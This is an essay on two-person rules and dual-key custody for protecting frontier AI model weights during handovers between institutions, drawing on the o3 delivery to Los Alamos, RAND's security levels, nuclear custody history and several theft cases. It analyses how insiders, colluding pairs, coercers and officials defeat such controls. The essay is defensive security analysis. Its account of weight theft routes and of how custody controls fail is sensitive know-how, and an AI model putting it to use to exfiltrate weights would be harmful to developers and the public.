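# Two-person rules and dual-key custody for AI model weights during transfers

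## Model weights, custody and the moment of transfer

Two-person rules and dual-key custody keep any one person or institution from taking or using a dangerous object alone. The best-known examples come from nuclear weapons, where a two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with the weapon, and a dual-key arrangement requires two separate authorities, often two states, to act before the weapon will work. A permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon, prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Proposals for protecting the weights of frontier AI models, the files of learned numbers that the most capable AI systems run on, now include these practices and digital counterparts of them. The proposals matter most when weights pass from one institution to another, because an insider or an official might copy or seize them on the way.

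### The transfer to Los Alamos

Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, describes one such transfer. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then among OpenAI's newest reasoning models, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. The laboratory's computers aren't connected to the wider internet, which is presumably why OpenAI delivered the weights by hand.

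Los Alamos National Laboratory never gave an exact date for Venado's move to a classified network. The move was still a plan when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the partnership on 30 January. On 1 May, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) referred to the machine's future work "as it moves to a classified network" and quoted Mark Chadwick, an associate director, as saying that the move had "happened quickly". On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". Keating puts the move in August, but the laboratory's statements indicate that it was under way in May, and "earlier this year" would be an odd way to describe something done that same month. August is more likely the date of the announcement than of the move. If so, the weights arrived while the machine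 was passing from one set of security rules to another.

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said in its announcements whether the files were encrypted, who held the keys, whether a second person had to be present whenever the briefcases were open, or what happened to the storage devices afterwards. This silence is normal for a classified site and is not evidence of carelessness. The one visible precaution, the armed escort, is also the one that protects least against insiders. Guards can stop a robbery on the road, but they cannot tell whether the person holding the briefcase copied the files the night before.

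### What the briefcases held

An AI model of this type is a mathematical function with a fixed structure, called its architecture, and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training runs the function on enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights then contain whatever the model has learned, and anyone who has them needs only modest software and suitable chips to run the model.

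Stolen weights are valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from how the weights are laid out. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are for 2024 models, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison would hold even if they were well off. A thief who runs a private copy also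 escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions, including account suspension.

In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called a model "just a large file of numbers on a server" and compared its theft to Nazi Germany obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is apt in that the owner of a copied model still has the original and may not notice the theft. But it overstates the loss, because a stolen file gives the thief only one model. Building its successor takes research methods, which Aschenbrenner listed as a separate asset to protect.

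The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. RAND estimated that frontier models had reached terabytes by 2024 and expected them to grow. It counted this size as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes over a network is easier to notice and block than a small one. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights. Most of the advantage disappears in a physical handover, because two terabytes fit on a portable drive and can be read in a little over half an hour at one gigabyte per second.

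Encryption is the standard way to make such a drive safe to lose. An encryption program combines the readable file, called plaintext, with a key, a random number commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long. The result is ciphertext, a file of about the same size that looks like noise. In the simplest arrangement, the same key turns the ciphertext back into plaintext. If the method is sound and the key is random, a thief without the key can do no better than guess among 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many for any computer to search. Custodians then have to guard 32 bytes instead of terabytes. But a key fits on a slip of paper, so a dishonest custodian can take it far more easily than the weights. A thief can also keep stolen ciphertext for years and wait for the key to leak. Finally, processors ordinarily compute on plaintext, so someone has to decrypt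 the weights before the model can run, and the encryption used for the journey no longer protects them after that.

### Possession, use and authority

Custody of an object means responsibility for it together with physical control of it. Custody is different from the ability to use the object, and both are different from the authority to decide on its use. A soldier who guards a warhead has custody of it, but if it has a coded lock and he does not know the code, he cannot use it. A colleague who knows the code still has no authority to order its use. In the United States, that authority belongs to the president.

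Possession of model weights means holding the file, in any form. The ability to use them requires the plaintext, or the ciphertext and its key, along with hardware to run the model. Authority is the right, under a contract, law or internal policy, to decide who runs the model and for what purpose. A rule can protect one of these without protecting the others. Encryption, for example, does not stop a courier from keeping the drive, but he cannot use the weights without the key. A contract that limits the recipient to certain uses cannot physically prevent other uses once the recipient holds the plaintext.

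At Los Alamos, possession of the model, use of it and authority over it were separated. The weights went onto a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which says that a company called Triad National Security manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia can put questions to the model from their own desktop computers, which doesn't require them to possess or read the weights. OpenAI kept at least some say over the model's use. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with its own security-cleared researchers. OpenAI did not say whether those researchers can forbid a use or only advise against it.

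### Why a handover is a weak moment

RAND listed 38 routes to stealing weights, including the existence of additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, which it grouped with attacks that bypass an organisation's main security system. A transfer deliberately creates such a copy. Before the transfer, the weights sit on the developer's servers, behind the defences the developer has built up. In transit, they also sit on a drive protected only by its encryption and its escort. After installation there are three copies, until someone erases the drive and someone else can confirm it.

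A handover also requires access that daily operation does not. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted reading of the full weights, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that answer requests and resist copying. Moving a model to another institution, however, means exporting the whole file. At least one person at the sending end must be able to read all of it, and at least one at the receiving end must be able to write all of it, so staff at both organisations could make a private copy.

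Responsibility also becomes unclear during a transfer. The Los Alamos deployment involved OpenAI, its partner Microsoft, the company that runs the laboratory, the federal agency above it and users at two other laboratories. If a copy of the weights later turned up elsewhere, each organisation could check its own records and truthfully report nothing wrong, because none of those records covered the hour when the briefcase was passing between them. Setting a clear rule for who is responsible for the weights at each moment takes little effort, but the parties have to agree on it before the courier leaves.

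The people involved in a transfer are often strangers. This can weaken a two-person rule, because each person must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other, and an engineer who has never seen the sender's export procedure cannot tell an improper step from a routine one. An armed guard is even less likely to spot an improper step. But strangers with different employers have had little chance to conspire, which is a good reason to draw one person from each institution, provided that both have trained on the same procedure.

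A model may be in more danger during its years of service than during a handover. RAND assumed that commercial models must remain available online, which exposes them to attack for as long as they are in service. A transfer may last only hours or days, at a time the parties choose, so heavy protection is more practical. A company can keep two trained people beside a briefcase for an afternoon, even if it could never staff every server that way all year.

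### Four adversaries

The lone insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it without help, such as an engineer who prepares the drive and makes a second one for himself. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who disagreed about many threats but agreed that insiders were a concern. Some insiders decide to steal after they are hired, for money or out of grievance. Others join in order to steal, which RAND listed as "candidate placement".

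Any safeguard that requires two people to cooperate offers little protection against a colluding pair, because both have agreed to take part in the theft. The safeguard is strong only if one person's dishonesty doesn't make the other's more likely, and that condition fails when a foreign intelligence service recruits both.

An outsider with no access of his own can get it by threatening or blackmailing staff. RAND listed extortion next to bribery among its human-intelligence attacks, but a custody rule has to address the two differently. Screening employees for loyalty may catch those open to a bribe, but it will not catch a loyal employee whose family is under threat. A rule that makes it impossible for that employee to hand over the weights alone may help, provided the coercer knows about it in advance and cannot also reach the second person.

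The official with legal or physical power is the hardest to classify, because he may be acting lawfully. He may hold a court order or a government directive, or he may bring soldiers. RAND's catalogue contains related cases: pressure on an organisation as a whole, armed break-ins and military takeover. Such an official does not need to evade a custody procedure if he can order the key-holders to carry it out correctly for him. In a transfer between countries, he may work for the sender's government, the recipient's, or that of a state along the route. At Los Alamos, the recipient was a government laboratory, so it belonged to the same state that had power over the sender.

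### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND's 2024 report also introduced a scale for protecting weights, and later standards build on it. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably withstand amateurs. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professional attackers, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND derived the levels by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route of attack was for each class of attacker. In general, a defence against a given route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route.

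A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), argued that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, so the scale is less certain for the threats that matter most when weights are carried in a briefcase. They also disagreed more about states than about less capable attackers.

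Two of the four adversaries, insiders and officials, don't fit neatly into RAND's security levels. RAND counted disgruntled employees among the third class of attackers, but an insider working for a major state has that state's resources, and a system built to SL3 may not stop them. Officials are hard to place because most of RAND's analysis of states concerns a foreign power trying to take the weights in secret. RAND warned that organisations would have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

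## The two-person rule and its record

The two-person rule guards against an insider acting alone. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes the rule as "the most important aspect of procedural security" for American nuclear weapons. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Both must have a security clearance, be certified by a personnel reliability programme and know the task. Each must also be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action.

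### What the rule requires

The two-person rule requires both people to be present for as long as the access lasts. A colleague who signs a form the next morning or leaves the room halfway through has not satisfied it. Someone left alone with model weights for about half an hour could copy all of them.

The US Air Force authorises a person to work on nuclear weapons only if they hold a reliability certificate, have completed its nuclear safety training, know the task, can quickly detect a wrong or unlawful act, and are assigned to that task. Pedersen listed these criteria in *Two-Person Control* (2017), a review of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. He noted that an earlier Navy-sponsored report had not included the ability to detect a wrong act. Adding this criterion meant that the second person had to do more than stand and watch.

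Airlines have argued over this requirement. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, crashed an airliner into the French Alps after the captain left him alone in the cockpit to use the lavatory. Canada and the United States soon required two people in the cockpit at all times, so on a flight with two pilots, someone else must step in whenever one of them leaves. The European Cockpit Association, which represents 38,000 pilots, objected that the stand-in might not know how to fly and might have passed a weaker background check. Many pilots who answered a survey by the European regulator agreed that the measure created more risk than it removed, and in late 2016 the regulator proposed letting each airline decide. The pilots had a point, because a stand-in who can't read the instruments may not notice the start of a descent. But even an unskilled second person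 has some value when the wrong act is obvious, and a stand-in could have opened the door for the captain, whom Lubitz had locked out.

In nuclear work, the Air Force designates no-lone zones, which nobody may enter without a second authorised person. Equipment can also be laid out to enforce the rule. Wellerstein noted in *Two-man rule* (2018) that the launch switches of the Titan II, an American missile, were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at the same time. American submarines instead involved more people. Pedersen cited a 1987 study in which two teams of officers, neither including the captain, verified a launch order, and crew members with no part in the launch sequence held the keys until then. These measures govern how a crew carries out an order, since the president alone decides whether to launch.

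Screening reduces the chance that either member of a pair is dishonest or unstable. Before assigning people to nuclear duties, the Department of Defense conducts a security clearance investigation of each candidate, evaluates their health, reads their personnel file, verifies their qualifications and interviews them. The interviewer stresses the importance of the job and gives them a chance to disclose anything that might affect the decision. Officials periodically re-evaluate those they accept and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard from nuclear duties.

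It is unclear how well such screening predicts behaviour. Pedersen quoted a representative of the credit-reporting company TransUnion, who told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research showing a statistical correlation between a person's credit report and their likelihood of committing fraud. Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, had recorded Lubitz as "100 percent fit" for duty.

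### Origins in gold shipments and bank vaults

Pedersen traced the two-person rule to companies that looked after other people's valuables before the Cold War, when many people think the rule was invented. In his earliest example, from 1855, the South-Eastern Railway Company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes with two locks that needed different keys. According to Pedersen, the company kept one key in London and the other at Folkestone, on the coast, so that nobody could open the safes on the train. According to an 1859 account that he also cited, however, two company agents and a ship's captain each had both keys.

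A career criminal named Edward Ager obtained copies of both keys with the help of insiders and stole gold from the safes between London and Folkestone. Officials in Boulogne discovered the theft when they weighed the boxes and found one about forty pounds lighter than in London. The locks had worked, but the company had guarded the keys poorly. An employee kept one of them in an unlocked cupboard.

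American banks developed the practice further because they feared lawsuits. Customers who rented a safe-deposit box sometimes claimed that its contents had vanished, and the bank then had to show that its staff were not to blame. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys to a box, sometimes out of the customer's sight. It advised companies never to keep a customer's key, and to have two people present whenever the vault opened or closed. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company could tell the courts that opening a box required the customer and the company to act together.

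A second person also protects an honest custodian from false accusation. If a copy of the weights turns up after a handover, each institution will want to prove that none of its employees was ever alone with the file.

Pedersen organised his review around three questions for anyone designing such a control: what threatens the asset, how the control should fit that threat, and how the designer can know that the people operating it are protecting their own access. The control can be a piece of engineering, such as a vault with two locks, or a procedure people must follow. The railway had recognised the threat and bought suitable safes, but it had no good way of knowing whether its staff were protecting their own access.

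### What a second person is worth

A theft under the two-person rule needs both people to be corrupt, or one to be corrupt and the other to fail to notice. Leaving carelessness aside for the moment, the probability of a corrupt pair is

P(both corrupt) = P(first corrupt) × P(second corrupt, given that the first is).

Suppose each person is corruptible with probability 0.01. If the two are independent, the probability that both are corruptible and the pair fails is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundred times lower than for a single custodian.

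Suppose that one person's corruption raises the chance of the other's to 0.3, perhaps because they are friends or because the same foreign service has approached both. The pair then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, thirty times the 0.0001 for independent custodians and only about three times safer than one custodian alone. If one person's corruption guaranteed the other's, the second person would add no protection.

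Better screening reduces risk less for a linked pair than for an independent one. If screening halves each person's chance of being corruptible and leaves the link at 0.3, the risk falls by half for the linked pair, to 0.0015, and by three quarters for an independent pair, to 0.000025. A manager whose custodians are close friends would gain more from separating them than from better screening, since breaking the link entirely cuts the risk by a factor of thirty. These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often nuclear custodians or AI engineers are open to corruption, or how strongly one affects another.

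Laboratory experiments suggest that the link can be strong. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had one participant roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported a number too. Both earned money whenever the two reports matched. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time. Twenty pairs, playing twenty rounds each, reported matches 81.5 per cent of the time. People who rolled both dice alone also cheated, but less often.

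Jan Schickora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) tested the rule more directly, in an experiment. The four-eyes principle is the business name for requiring two people to approve a decision. Participants played public officials who could take a bribe in return for a favour that harmed others. Corruption was higher when two officials had to decide jointly than when one decided alone.

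Neither result gives a rate that a custodian could use. The participants played for small sums, faced no prison sentence and had no security training. The die-rolling pairs also shared the profits of lying, whereas a second custodian normally gains nothing from a theft unless the thief shares the proceeds. Weisel and Shalvi found less cheating when they reduced or removed either partner's incentive to lie. This supports pairing people from different institutions, as long as the two institutions do not both benefit from the same breach.

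Thefts prevented by the two-person rule are hard to count, because a would-be thief who gives up usually leaves no record. The harm from not having the rule is easier to see. In 2008 Terry Childs, the only person with the passwords to San Francisco's computer network, locked the city out of it for weeks, and at first refused to give them up even after his arrest. A second administrator with full access would have prevented the lockout, but could also have misused the network. The two-person rule avoids this trade-off only if neither administrator can make a dangerous change alone.

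### Coercion of both key-holders

A robber who can threaten one key-holder can usually threaten two, and their honesty then offers no protection. On 26 November 1983, six armed men entered a warehouse near Heathrow Airport owned by the security company Brink's-Mat. Two guards each knew part of the vault's combination and held keys to it. An employee working with the robbers had told them who these guards were. The robbers threatened to kill the guards, the guards gave in, and the robbers left with three tons of gold.

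The two-person control kept the insider from opening the vault himself. But he could give the robbers a key to the front door, information about the alarm, and the names of the two people who could open the vault, which were nearly as useful as the combination.

In December 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland held the family of Chris Ward, an official at the Northern Bank in Belfast, and kidnapped the wife of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. Both men had keys to the vault. The next day they went to work as usual, waited until their colleagues had gone home at six, and let the robbers in to take £26.5 million. Prosecutors later accused Ward of taking part in the plot, but he was acquitted.

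Screening does little against this kind of pressure, and a devoted parent who passes every check might be easier to coerce than someone with no family. Pedersen found no historical document describing any practice for protecting custodians from extreme threats. The old bank literature covered the need for honest and prudent employees, but not how to protect them.

Some modern routines do guard against coercion by keeping the pair apart. A security consultant for credit unions recommends that one employee enter the branch in the morning while another watches from outside and stays on the phone. The first employee cannot open the vault alone, and the second calls the police if she does not come back out in time. A robber waiting inside can seize only one of the two people he needs. The routine would not have helped in Belfast, where the robbers had reached both men at home the night before.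 To protect against an attack like that, a bank can use a time lock, which stays shut until a set hour even if someone enters the right combination. It can also conceal who holds the keys, or choose the key-holders too late for anyone to find their families.

### Shared carelessness at Minot

On 30 August 2007, the crew of an American B-52 bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without knowing the warheads were on board. The flight was supposed to carry twelve missiles without nuclear warheads, six under each wing on a frame called a pylon. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot had changed the plan to substitute one pylon for another but had not updated the documents that the crews used every day. As a result, one of the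 pylons the crews collected still carried nuclear warheads.

Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage facility had to verify the payload of every missile before any other work began, but did not do so properly. The convoy crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft and the aircrew were all supposed to verify the payloads again, but none of them followed the procedure. An officer on the bomber inspected only one of the two pylons, the one without nuclear warheads, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. After the bomber landed at Barksdale, the weapons sat unnoticed on the ramp for nine hours, until the convoy crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

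The four groups at Minot were not independent checks. If they had been, and each had overlooked a live warhead one time in ten, all four would have overlooked it once in 10,000 movements. But all four believed the missiles were harmless, and they shared habits that had weakened over the years. The initial verification should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun to connect the trailer before it was finished. Minot had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 it was using a single sheet of paper. Some crews elsewhere in the bomber force told the Defense Science Board that they did not take "verify" to mean a physical check.

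The bomber force had also abandoned a safeguard that would apply directly to model weights. Crews used to physically check the serial numbers and sign a formal record of the change of custody whenever weapons passed from one crew to the next. The Air Force kept this practice for the warheads of intercontinental missiles, which routinely travel off base. A person who signs can still be careless, but having to state that he has looked at a particular object makes it harder for him to rely on the crew before him. The board recommended bringing the signatures back.

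Inspectors had missed the decline. Their exercises required little of crews, sometimes only preparing a single aircraft, so crews could pass without showing how they handled weapons on an ordinary day. The board also blamed a decade of falling attention to nuclear work after the Cold War. Nobody at Minot was trying to steal anything, so the incident does not show that a second person is useless against theft. But a thief could have exploited the same habits, because people who do not look at what they are signing for won't notice a substitution.

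### Incomplete adoption at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) adopted two-person controls after a contractor, Edward Snowden, removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency responded with 40 security measures, one of which required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms. In June 2015 it told Congress that 34 of the 40 were complete.

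Auditors then assessed seven of the measures in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The agency had fully carried out two, partly carried out two others, including two-person access, and failed to carry out the other three effectively. It had no guidance on managing keys, and at three of the four sites they visited, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unlocked sensitive equipment. Anyone who got into such a room could reach the machines directly. The two-person rule still protected against someone entering alone, but inside the room, security depended on whether that person's companion was paying attention.

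The audit also covered the NSA's data transfer agents, who are allowed to use removable media to move data on and off its systems, a job very close to that of a courier of weights. Before the reforms, the agency did not know how many agents it had, because it had kept the list by hand and the file had become corrupted. It made them all reapply, declared in March 2014 that it had reduced their number, and then approved more and more over the following year. The Department of Defense Inspector General found no reliable starting figure to support the claimed reduction. An organisation needs an accurate list of who can move data to tell whether it has paired all of them.

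The agency replied that it had acted urgently and that no single measure could remove the danger from insiders. The auditors accepted that it had reduced some of the risk, but thought it could have done more with a proper plan. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), an article on the audit after its declassification, reported that the NSA was still not fully implementing the protections it needed. The audit describes the agency in mid-2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures. The NSA has far more experience of secrecy than any AI company. An AI company that announces a two-person rule should expect questions about its locks and its list of exceptions.

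### Unreadable approvals and keys in the same hands

Cryptocurrency companies often protect large sums by requiring several people to approve a payment with separate digital keys. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that used this method. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The approvers' screens displayed a routine transfer, but the instruction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet, so the theft did not require any of them to be corrupt.

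Several authorised people at Bybit each approved the transaction separately, but none of them could recognise that it was wrong. They all relied on the same software to describe it, so one false display could mislead them all. Another signer using that display would have seen the same routine transfer. That signer would have added protection only if he had a separate way to read the instruction and knew enough to understand it. An engineer faces the same problem if he approves an export of weights from a summary without reading the command.

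Pedersen described a system, tested by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, that requires the second person to repeat the work instead of only approving it. Two administrators each make the same change on their own copy of a computer system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. The researchers asked users to plant a hidden way into the computer system, without telling them what kind to use. The users chose different kinds and put them in different places, so the comparison detected every one. Repeating the work takes longer than approving it, but the extra time seems acceptable for a rare operation such as a weight transfer. Two colluding administrators could still agree on the same change.

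The Ronin theft of March 2022 shows what happens when one organisation can use keys that are supposed to belong to several. Ronin is a network for moving cryptocurrency that was built around an online game, Axie Infinity. It had nine key-holders, and five had to approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the keys. A fifth belonged to a separate organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period and never withdrew the permission. Thieves who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore produce all five approvals. They took more than $600 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

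The scheme was meant to force a thief to compromise five of nine parties, but compromising one company was enough. Such a quorum guarantees only that fewer than five keys will not work. It does not control who has access to the keys. Temporary permissions are especially dangerous during a transfer, when people are in a hurry and may ask a colleague to stand in for someone who is delayed.

### When more guards make less security

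After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that such efforts could increase the risks they were meant to reduce, for three reasons. First, a single cause may disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-mode error. A guard can be that cause, and every new recruit is another possible insider. Second, people may make less effort when they think colleagues will do the work, a habit known as social shirking. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

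Don Norman, a writer on design, supported Sagan in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) with the example of aircraft hydraulics, where backup lines are little help if one accident can cut them all. Minot fits the description of social shirking, since four groups had the same duty and each could assume that another had done it.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, gave the most detailed reply in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted that guards are not independent machine parts and raised further concerns. A site that expands in a hurry may overwork its guards, shorten their training or weaken its background checks. But he also pointed out that a very small force may not have enough people to operate a two-person rule, and noted that Russia's nuclear guard forces use a three-man rule.

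Bunn's main objection was that nobody knew how strong Sagan's effects were. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a single guard would be 75 per cent effective and that each extra guard would subtract 15 percentage points from the effectiveness of every member of the force. With six guards, everyone's effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every addition instead. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack and the remaining failures are independent, the force as a whole is effective with probability 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of guards and e is the effectiveness of each. The three assumptions then give these results:

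| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even under the harshest assumption, a second guard improves security, and problems begin with the third. Sagan's argument is therefore stronger against large groups of guards than against pairs, although his concern about common causes does apply to pairs, as the calculation with linked corruption showed. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. But a simulation can only show that the effects follow from its assumptions, so Bunn was right that someone has to measure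 them.

Choosing the pair carefully can solve part of the problem. According to a study that Pedersen cited, casinos have people from unrelated departments watch the counting of money, and often one is a cashier and the other works for the state's gaming commission. The two report to different superiors, so a manager who wants the job done quickly cannot pressure both. They are also less likely to be friends. Using people from separate employers would have the same advantages in a weight transfer.

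Rotating custodians also helps, although how much depends on who chooses the pairs. Suppose 100 people qualify as custodians and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least two are corrupt is 26 per cent, and the rule will not stop those two if they can arrange to work together. If someone else draws two names at random for a single transfer, the chance that both are corrupt is only 0.01 per cent.

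Random rotation is less reassuring for a permanent post. If a manager divides all 100 people into new pairs every day, two corrupt custodians have one chance in 99 of working together on any day, and they will probably have done so within 69 days. Each would still have to recognise that the other is corrupt. In a report, the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends rotation for a separate reason, to reduce complacency. Two honest people who have worked together for years may stop checking each other.

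None of these measures addresses overcompensation. A company that trusts its two-person rule may send weights to more places or skip an additional safeguard, which could cancel the rule's benefit. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, but he acknowledged that guards know when a test is under way and are less likely to shirk during one. A company could easily test a handover of weights without warning by having the sender put the wrong serial number on a drive and seeing whether anyone at the other end refuses to sign for it.

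## NATO dual keys and permissive action links

The two people in a two-person rule usually answer to the same commander. In the late 1950s, however, the United States had to share control with other governments because it was putting nuclear warheads on missiles and aircraft that its NATO allies operated. American law did not allow the allies to possess the warheads, and the allies did not want an American general to be able to start a nuclear war from their territory without their consent. The first solution was to give each country a key. After inspectors saw that American custody gave little real control at some bases, the United States added a coded lock, the permissive action link (PAL), to the weapon itself.

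### What American custody meant

The 1978 *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), begins with the transfer of the plutonium for the first atomic test device from the scientists of Los Alamos to the Army. The transfer took place on 13 July 1945, when Brigadier General T. F. Farrell signed a receipt for the plutonium and gave the receipt to Louis Slotin, who was in charge of the nuclear assembly. A year later Congress put nuclear weapons under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces did not gain full custody of the weapons at their own storage sites until 1959.

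Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American nuclear weapon. The Act did not use the word "custody". John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, seems to have introduced it in December 1957, when he offered NATO warheads "under U.S. custody". NATO's military headquarters in Europe then defined custody as enough American control over access that it would take an act of force to obtain a weapon, or information about one, without authorisation. Nobody specified how much force, so under a literal reading a single sentry was enough, since an ally would have to overpower him.

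In 1958 the Eisenhower administration asked Congress to relax the law so that it could share more information and equipment with allies. Officials assured the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, that American forces would keep custody of the nuclear components and store them apart from the aircraft or missile. An ally would then have had to break into an American store to get a working weapon. Within two years the military had stopped storing the components separately for some of the most powerful weapons in Europe.

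### Thor's two keys

In February 1958, Britain agreed to take Thor, an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Britain eventually had sixty. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the United States first proposed to man the sites with its own servicemen, but the British government disliked the idea because of political pressure at home. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated the missiles instead, and American officers kept control of the warheads.

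Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, reconstructed the launch procedure from archives and the testimony of RAF officers. Each squadron had to receive two launch orders. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the United States' long-range nuclear bombers and missiles, sent one through an American headquarters in Britain, and the British Air Ministry sent the other through RAF Bomber Command. The crew then began a 15-minute countdown, in which they checked the equipment, raised the missile, entered the target, loaded the fuel and switched the missile to its own power. They turned the keys at the end, after authenticating launch codes.

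The RAF officer's key launched the missile, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. Without the first key the missile stayed on the ground, and without the second Britain could at best launch it with an unarmed warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike, and Britain could not carry one out, even in its own defence, unless Washington agreed.

Besides holding the key, the American detachment at each squadron kept and maintained the warheads, received and acted on American release orders, ran the US Air Force's communications, and trained the RAF, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The separate communications mattered because an officer who depends on his ally's telephone line cannot tell whether his own government has given the order.

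The original plan was to keep the warheads in storage until a crisis. The missiles would take 57 hours to prepare if the warheads were stored at Lakenheath, an air base in the east of England, and 24 hours if they were stored at the main Thor bases. With the warheads already fitted, the crews needed 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the decision was made in May 1960 to fit the warheads permanently.

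Before that decision, American officers kept the warhead under lock. Afterwards it sat on top of a British missile, and they held one of the two firing keys. Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, was told bluntly that if one firing key amounted to exclusive custody, the ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody too. The Defense Department conceded that two keys meant joint control of the missile, but insisted that the American officer's power to stop a launch gave the United States "full possession of the weapon".

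In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey defended Congress's oversight role and argued that the United States had joint custody at most. He had the better case, because the American key could stop the RAF from firing the warhead but could not stop anyone from removing the warhead from the missile and driving away with it. Ramey also complained that the Joint Committee had officially learned of the two-key system only by asking about it. The Defense Department still classified the system as secret after newspapers had printed photographs of an American major with his key.

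An early mechanical fault in the dual keys let an RAF launch officer accidentally arm a Thor missile in 1960 by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then set about correcting the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve them. Twigge and Scott thought it perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed a missile without American consent, but found it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in the launch.

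The British veto was stronger in practice than the formally equal American one, because the RAF supplied nearly everyone on the site and the American officer would have been alone in a dispute. An institution that sends one employee with a key to another institution's building is in much the same position as the Americans were.

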